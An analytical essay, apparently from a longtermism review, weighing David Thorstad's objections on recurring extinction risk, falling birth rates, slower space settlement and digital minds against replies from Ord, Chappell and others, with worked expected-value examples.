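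EA Forum's *Time of perils* page quotes a more detailed case from Carl Shulman, who thinks existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. In his account, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop pandemics, local production would let supply chains regrow, and aligned AI would block misaligned AI. AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman at least proposes mechanisms for reducing the dangers that worry people most. Gradual progress in AI could supply several of them, so doubts about a singularity aren't enough to refute his case.

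A permanent fall in risk is harder to secure. If one century in every hundred carries a 20% risk, humanity can expect only about 500 more centuries, even if the other 99 carry none.

### Who has to make the case

In 2022, Thorstad concluded that the Time of Perils hypothesis is "probably false". The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, unless an equally large chance of something terrible cancels it. A critic therefore has to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely. The averaging example supports this reasoning, since a scenario with 10% credence supplied nearly all the expected lives.

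Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (December 2025), where he calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He points out that the hypothesis combines several strong claims: the risk is 10 to 20% this century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. He doesn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵. People can invent countless stories about the future, and most must be very improbable because they can't all be true. For example, he would happily assign a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He says that anyone who wants a higher probability for their own story has to argue for it.

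Chappell replied under the post that Thorstad was treating his own starting probabilities as the default. He argued that being nearly certain risk will never fall is itself an extreme position. He also complained that Thorstad had misread his essay, which was meant to explain how expected value works, not to defend a particular probability. Thorstad responded that his academic readers already know how uncertainty works, and that he had called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive" to let those readers choose their own probabilities.

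Mathers gave the best answer to the comparison with carols, which is that people want to avoid catastrophe and will probably keep trying to for as long as they exist, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. That is a good reason to think lasting safety far more likely than endless carols, though it doesn't let us work out how likely. Mathers would probably agree with Chappell in rejecting any probability below about 1 in 10,000.

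Another commenter, tobycrisford, had raised a different worry under Chappell's essay. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the fiftieth century and then halves every century, it falls to about 10⁻¹⁸ by the hundredth, and an estimate that low seems absurdly confident. The commenter withdrew the objection after realising that the risk can fall much more slowly. If it is proportional to 1/n in the nth century, the expected length of the future can still grow without limit.

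Over a finite period, the expected length of humanity's future depends on where the risk starts. With a risk of 1/(n + 1), which starts at 50%, humanity can expect only about 16 more centuries within the next billion years. With a risk of 20%/n, which is 20% this century, 10% in the next and 2% in the tenth, it can expect about 430,000 centuries and has a 3% chance of lasting the full billion years. So the longtermist doesn't need a sudden drop in risk, but the decline has to continue. To bring about such a decline, Ord has proposed a constitution for humanity that would limit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget. Thorstad grants that a declining risk may require weaker assumptions than the usual Time of Perils models, but asks what would justify expecting a decline if technology drives the risk and is advancing rapidly.

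### How much the corrections cost

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks that longtermists can accept Thorstad's corrections. In a passage that *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes, the blogger assigns a 0.01% chance to there being 10⁵² future people and grants that recurring risk makes reducing extinction risk 100 times less valuable. Even then, the blogger argues, reducing the risk easily beats any short-term project.

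Thorstad calculates that a constant 20% risk per century reduces the totals by factors ranging from 2,500 (for the Earth) to 25 billion (for the Milky Way), a larger loss than the blogger's factor of 100. The blogger's factor makes sense only to someone who thinks humanity has about a 1% chance of reaching lasting safety, so it assumes an answer to the disputed question of how likely that is.

Whether longtermist spending still beats bednets after losing even a factor of 100 depends on what is being funded. On Greaves and MacAskill's Earth-bound estimate, AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets and would stay ahead, while pandemic prevention is already slightly behind. The blogger also suggests that any chance of infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number infinite. But as a commenter objected, every action has some chance of leading there, so the calculation can't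 favour one over another.

Thorstad's broader strategy is to add up the losses, which he calls "shedding zeroes". *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025) prompted a podcast host to post his explanation. Longtermists may claim an advantage of 10 or 15 orders of magnitude. If they give up eight over population and nine over the Time of Perils, they have none left. But this assumes that the losses multiply. If the same technology would make humanity both safe and numerous, someone who has already discounted for one shouldn't discount fully for the other.

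Other answers in the thread were mixed. Trammell, who knows Thorstad well, said that earlier work had refuted all of Thorstad's important arguments, and gave the example of Greaves and MacAskill's case for asteroid monitoring. That was a reply to a different Thorstad paper and doesn't deal with recurring risk. A commenter called David T pointed out that monitoring asteroids protects much less if AI may end humanity within decades.

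Vasco Grilo raised the problem, for both sides, that he knew of no model of how a cut in near-term extinction risk changes humanity's chance of reaching lasting safety. He suggested that the easiest way to prevent extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026. Thorstad's formula assumes that if humanity survives this century, it faces the usual level of risk in the next. If the danger has only been postponed by a year, the benefit is far smaller than the formula implies.

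### A break-even example

An invented example shows how much safety a longtermist would need to expect. Suppose $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction this century by one in a million. At $5,000 per life, the figure Thorstad takes from GiveWell, the same money spent on malaria nets saves 200,000 people. The two are equally good if extinction would cost

200,000 ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10¹¹ lives

That is 20 centuries at 10 billion lives each, a tiny fraction of Newberry's totals. If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth only five centuries, so the $1 billion saves 50,000 lives at $20,000 each, and the nets save four times as many lives per dollar. At a constant risk of 5%, the two cost the same per life saved.

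If the risk is 20% per century for three centuries and might then drop to 0.01% for good, a credence of between 0.2% and 0.3% in that drop is enough to match the nets. Many people who reject the Time of Perils hypothesis as unlikely would still give it that much credence. Someone who gives it a chance of one in 100,000 would buy nets, unless they also expect far more than 10 billion lives per century.

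### When a small chance supplies most of the value

At that break-even point, the chance that the $1 billion saves humanity and lasting safety follows is between one and two in a billion, yet it supplies about three-quarters of the benefit. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean a willingness to stake everything on such chances. Some thinkers would ignore very small probabilities, but the cut-offs listed in *Epistemics (Part 10)* differ widely: about 10⁻⁵ for Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ for Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for Bradley Monton. The chance in this example is below the first two and well above the third.

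Leonard Dung raised this in Mathers's thread by quoting the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that he is undecided about fanaticism because the alternatives have odd results too. For example, if there is a limit to how good the world can get, and 10 billion people already bring it halfway there, then adding 10²⁹⁷ more does no more good than the first 10 billion did.

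Ord suggested that Thorstad would do better to aim his criticism here. He thinks the longtermists' estimates may be roughly right as averages, but that much of the average comes from the extreme tail. In the example with 90% credence in a 20% risk, humanity will most probably last only a few more centuries, while the average is about 1,000 centuries. Ord sees a decent case against comparing prospects like these by their averages.

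## Carrying capacity, birth rates and digital minds

Newberry multiplies how long humanity lasts, which recurring risk affects, by the number of lives in each century. Thorstad's third objection is about the number of lives in each century. For futures in space, Newberry sets it at carrying capacity. Thorstad replies that the population may never come close to carrying capacity, because growth also depends on people wanting children.

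For most of history this made little difference. Populations grew until food ran short, as Thomas Malthus described in 1798. Since industrialisation, the world has been able to feed far more people than live in it, yet fertility has fallen from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. Thorstad lists women's empowerment, paid work, weaker religious belief and changing ideas about the family among the causes.

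### What happens after 2100

Newberry's estimate for the Earth assumes a steady population of 11 billion, which comes from the UN's 2019 projection for 2100 (10.9 billion before rounding, according to BioEdge's *Our greying planet*, 2019). But Pison (2019), in *How many humans tomorrow?*, notes that this projection has fertility falling to 1.9 children per woman by 2100. At that rate a population eventually shrinks, so the projection gives no reason to expect the population to stay at 11 billion.

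Population forecasts have since come down. The United Nations (2024) now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of only about 9 billion around 2056. Replacing 11 billion with 9 billion would cut Newberry's total by less than a fifth, but the total depends far more on the assumption that the population then holds steady.

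In *With a Whimper* (2023; published in *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025), Geruso and Spears drop that assumption. They follow the UN's projection to 2100 and then assume that every country settles at 1.66 children per woman, the US figure for 2020. Under these assumptions, fewer than 30 billion people are still to be born, compared with about 120 billion born so far.

The total is finite because each generation is a fixed fraction of the one before. Women need to have about 2.05 children each to replace their generation, slightly more than two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. At 1.66, each generation is 1.66 ÷ 2.05, or 81%, as large as the last. At today's 140 million births a year, a generation of 30 years has 4.2 billion births. Adding up all the generations gives

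4.2 billion × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 4.2 billion ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 22 billion

Geruso and Spears get slightly more because fertility stays higher in their model until after 2100. They also try other rates:

| Children per woman | Share of all human lives still to come | Year births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 23% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 18% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 15% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 14% | 2280 |
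| 1.0 | 14% | 2270 |

The exact rate hardly matters in this range, but it matters a lot closer to 2.05. By the simple sum above, a rate of 1.9 gives 57 billion births and a rate of 2.0 gives about 170 billion. At 2.05 or more, the number of births has no limit.

Geruso and Spears call 1.66 an illustration, and they doubt that the decline would continue down to the last couple. They worry that a population of a few million or a few hundred million would be easier to wipe out. Thorstad needs a stronger claim, because he treats 20 to 30 billion as all the people who will ever be born from now on. If humanity shrank to 100 million and stayed there for Newberry's million years, there would still be 10¹² future lives. That is a hundredth of Newberry's Earth-bound total, but about 40 times what Geruso and Spears project.

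They also cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková, who estimate a 90% chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300. If the other 10% led to Newberry's steady population of 11 billion, the expected total would be about 10¹³ lives, 50 times the break-even figure in the earlier comparison with malaria nets. Low birth rates might therefore reduce Newberry's estimate for Earth by one or two factors of ten, and by nearly four only if a lasting recovery is almost impossible.

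### Could birth rates recover?

Geruso and Spears count 27 countries with good data where women born in some year since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. The average has not since risen above 2 in any of them.

Some people expect high-fertility groups, such as the Amish, to make up a growing share of humanity until average fertility rises again. Demographers answer that fertility is falling in these groups too, and that many children leave the group or don't have as many children as their parents did. Geruso and Spears quote an estimate that differences between families raise fertility by only 4% on average in populations with fewer than 3 children per woman, which would lift a fertility rate of 1.66 to about 1.73. In a simulation they cite, a small group with consistently very high fertility took about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population.

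Thorstad reasonably expects norms to change over seven centuries. But Newberry's Earth-bound future lasts 10,000 centuries, which would give high-fertility cultures many chances to arise, and only one of them would have to last.

Others expect technology to make children easier to have and raise. Thorstad replies that fertility kept falling despite washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and much shorter working hours. This is a good reason to doubt that a little more convenience will help, though machines that did nearly all the work of raising a child would be a much bigger change than a washing machine. Geruso and Spears add that artificial wombs and robot nannies might come too late, because a shrinking population has fewer scientists to invent them. Their argument is weaker if AI takes over much of the research.

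Small differences in fertility have enormous effects over these timescales. At a steady 2.1 children per woman, each generation would be about 2.4% larger than the last. In about 27,000 years, humanity would grow two-billion-fold, enough to reach Newberry's capacity for the Solar System. At a steady 2.0, it would eventually die out. Nobody can forecast fertility that precisely for the next thousand years, let alone the next million.

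But over 27,000 years, or 270 centuries, an extinction risk of 20% per century would leave humanity almost no chance of surviving long enough to fill the Solar System. A risk of 1% per century would leave about a 7% chance. Slow growth therefore reduces Newberry's totals most when the risk also stays high.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Population models also affect which disasters are worth preventing. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between peace and a catastrophe that kills 99% of people is much smaller than the difference between that catastrophe and one that kills everyone. He reasoned that survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end all future generations. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025, Alexandrie and Eden ask whether the population would recover.

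They assume that governments care only about people alive today and spend their safety budgets optimally by that standard. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a share u of the current population and reduce the number of all present and future lives by a share w. Governments keep spending on each danger until the last dollar saves the same number of current lives everywhere. That dollar must then reduce the catastrophe's probability by an amount proportional to 1/u, so its long-run benefit is proportional to

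w ÷ u

For extinction, both shares are 1, so the ratio is 1. If the population fully recovers from lesser catastrophes, the ratio for those catastrophes is close to zero, and preventing extinction is the best use of a longtermist's money.

Whether the population recovers depends on what determines the number of births. If social norms determine family size, losing half the population today leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been, so the ratio of long-run loss to initial loss is 1. In the Barro-Becker model, a standard economic model in which parents weigh having children against their own consumption, a disaster that kills workers but spares machines raises wages. Parents then give up more income when they take time off to raise children, so they may have fewer. In one calibration of this model, the ratio reaches almost 2.4 when 35% of people die, a long-run loss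 of roughly 80%. Only the Malthusian model guarantees a recovery, because survivors have more land and food each and so have more children.

A war that destroys people and capital in equal proportion has lasting effects in both the social-norms model and the Barro-Becker model. If half the workers and half the factories are gone, wages stay the same, so people have no economic reason to have more children than before.

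Alexandrie and Eden describe an alternative to extinction prevention that combines bednets with enough new capital to keep the economy in proportion to the larger population, at a cost of about $45,000 per life saved. If the larger population persists forever and 10²⁴ lives are to come, spending $100 this way adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ future lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemic prevention, but only about a quarter of their figure for AI safety. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the number literally, since it requires today's fertility patterns to hold indefinitely.

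In 2026, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum objected that real projects don't target one size of disaster at a time. Better pandemic preparation reduces the chance of both mild outbreaks and extinction, so the separate budgets that the formula requires may not exist. The contributor thought this would narrow the differences between projects without showing which is best. The objection doesn't affect the argument about equal losses of people and capital. Another objection concerned faster space settlement. The chapter cites earlier work that found it much less cost-effective than preventing extinction, but that work assumed rather than estimated how much progress money could buy.

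The premise about governments also seems doubtful. If governments neglect some dangers even by their own standards, a longtermist could do more good by working on those dangers than the ratio implies.

Thorstad cites Alexandrie and Eden in support of his population objection, but they grant that most lives lie in the far future. They show that other goals may rival preventing extinction in value, which is compatible with Newberry's totals. Newberry's totals for space fit best with the Malthusian model, because he assumes that people multiply until they use all the available energy. Parfit's argument also works best in that model, although permanently expanding the supply of resources would then be valuable too.

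### Settling the stars more slowly

Thorstad next grants that people will multiply and settle space, and asks how fast. He uses a model by Christian Tarsney that compares two ways to spend $1 million. One buys 10,000 years of healthy life today. The other slightly raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. In the model, if humanity survives, it then spreads through space in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The second option is better if the later extinction risk is below about 1.34% per century.

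Thorstad thinks settlers would stay on a new planet until it became crowded. He assumes this would take a thousand years and that the next star is five light-years away, so the frontier would advance at 0.5% of the speed of light. The long-term option is then better only if the risk is below about 0.145% per century.

Settlement becomes 20 times slower, but the required risk falls only about ninefold. The volume of space settled grows with the cube of speed × time. Adding up the value over all the years humanity might survive makes the benefit from other stars roughly proportional to

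speed³ ÷ risk⁴

A 20-fold cut in speed divides this by 8,000, and a roughly ninefold cut in risk offsets that. Thorstad says that at the old threshold of 1.34%, the short-term option is now 500 times as valuable as the long-term one. He understates his result. The formula gives nearly 5,000, because life on Earth still adds some value.

Uncertainty about the speed of expansion offsets much of this effect. For someone who gives the faster expansion a 10% chance, the threshold is about 0.76%, more than half of Tarsney's. The most eager settlers also set the frontier's pace, and they needn't wait for their planet to fill up. The model concerns risk after the next thousand years, so estimates of 15 to 20% for this century don't show whether humanity will meet either threshold.

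### Is carrying capacity a reasonable guess?

Ord defended carrying capacity in his comments on Thorstad's paper. He granted that it is probably a poor guide to population in many situations, but thought it better than extrapolating current trends for millions of years. He agreed that longtermists should add cases of permanent population collapse to their estimates, but didn't expect this to change the averages much.

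Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humanity will use space to create as many happy minds as possible, but argues that even a 1% chance of this would reduce the expected total by only a factor of 100. In Newberry's scenario where biological humans fill the Solar System, that would leave 10²⁵ expected lives. For this scenario to contribute fewer than the 10¹⁴ lives of the Earth-bound estimate, someone would need a credence below 10⁻¹³ that people will fill the Solar System and last as long as Newberry assumes.

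Ord is right that nobody should extrapolate a fertility rate for a million years. But full capacity still isn't a good central guess, because many populations are possible between extinction and a Solar System with 2 × 10¹⁹ people. As Thorstad himself points out, someone can reject the gloomy forecasts without accepting the most optimistic ones. His objection greatly lowers the typical population we should expect, but it lowers the average across possible futures much less, unless full settlement is extremely unlikely.

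### Populations that don't depend on births

Digital persons account for most of Newberry's total, and birth rates don't limit their numbers. Thorstad leaves them out of his population objection because he considers it an open question whether they are possible, likely or valuable, and because their numbers might change quite differently from human numbers. He later concedes that digital populations designed to value expansion may be far more likely than humans to approach the maximum. He adds that people who take this seriously may want to put the safety of digital populations ahead of human welfare, and he leaves readers to judge that implication.

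The concession also complicates the case for preventing human extinction. If an AI destroyed humanity and then filled the Solar System with digital persons, those digital lives would not be lost. Newberry's digital totals measure the loss from human extinction only if digital persons would die out with humanity or never exist without it.

Newberry cites two surveys in support of digital persons. In the 2016 survey, machine-learning experts gave on average a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In the 2014 survey, only 16.5% of respondents expected that AI would never be able to do most human jobs. Progress since then has made capable AI much easier to believe in. But both questions were about work, and a system can do a job without feeling anything or having interests of its own. On whether digital persons are possible, Newberry says that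 he knows of no compelling reason why they wouldn't be. That justifies some credence in them, but doesn't establish how much.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts AI systems that look like candidates for moral concern without deciding whether they matter morally. To be counted, a system must have several of these traits, though not necessarily all: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He thinks current systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way.

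He makes two estimates. For the first, he considers possible uses, such as virtual friends, assistants and robot pets, and estimates how many customers would adopt each. For the second, he projects the world's supply of AI chips and assumes that 0.01% of the computing power (0.1% in the optimistic version) goes to digital minds.

| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high end (97.5th percentile) | Chips, moderate | Chips, optimistic |
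|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 million | 2 billion | 44 million | 500 million |
| 2035 | 250 million | 20 billion | 530 million | 14 billion |
| 2040 | 560 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 110 billion |
| 2045 | 870 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 250 billion |

These are not lives in Newberry's sense. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend runs for about six hours a week, so a billion of them would be equivalent to only 36 million running continuously. Even if each one counted as a full person, his median for 2045 would be about 160,000 times smaller than the 140 trillion digital persons Newberry thinks the Earth could support. The gap doesn't refute Newberry's figure, which is meant for the distant future, because Shiller looks only a few decades ahead.

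Still, like Thorstad on human populations, Shiller finds a gap between what resources allow and what people want. He expects enough computing power for most of the digital minds people want, so he thinks demand will usually limit their number. Demand for companions depends on how many humans there are, and a shrinking human population would want fewer. Demand for AI workers and the inhabitants of simulations doesn't depend on human numbers in this way. These two kinds are unlikely to be the most numerous, but they make up most of Shiller's expected total because they exist in enormous numbers in a few improbable scenarios.
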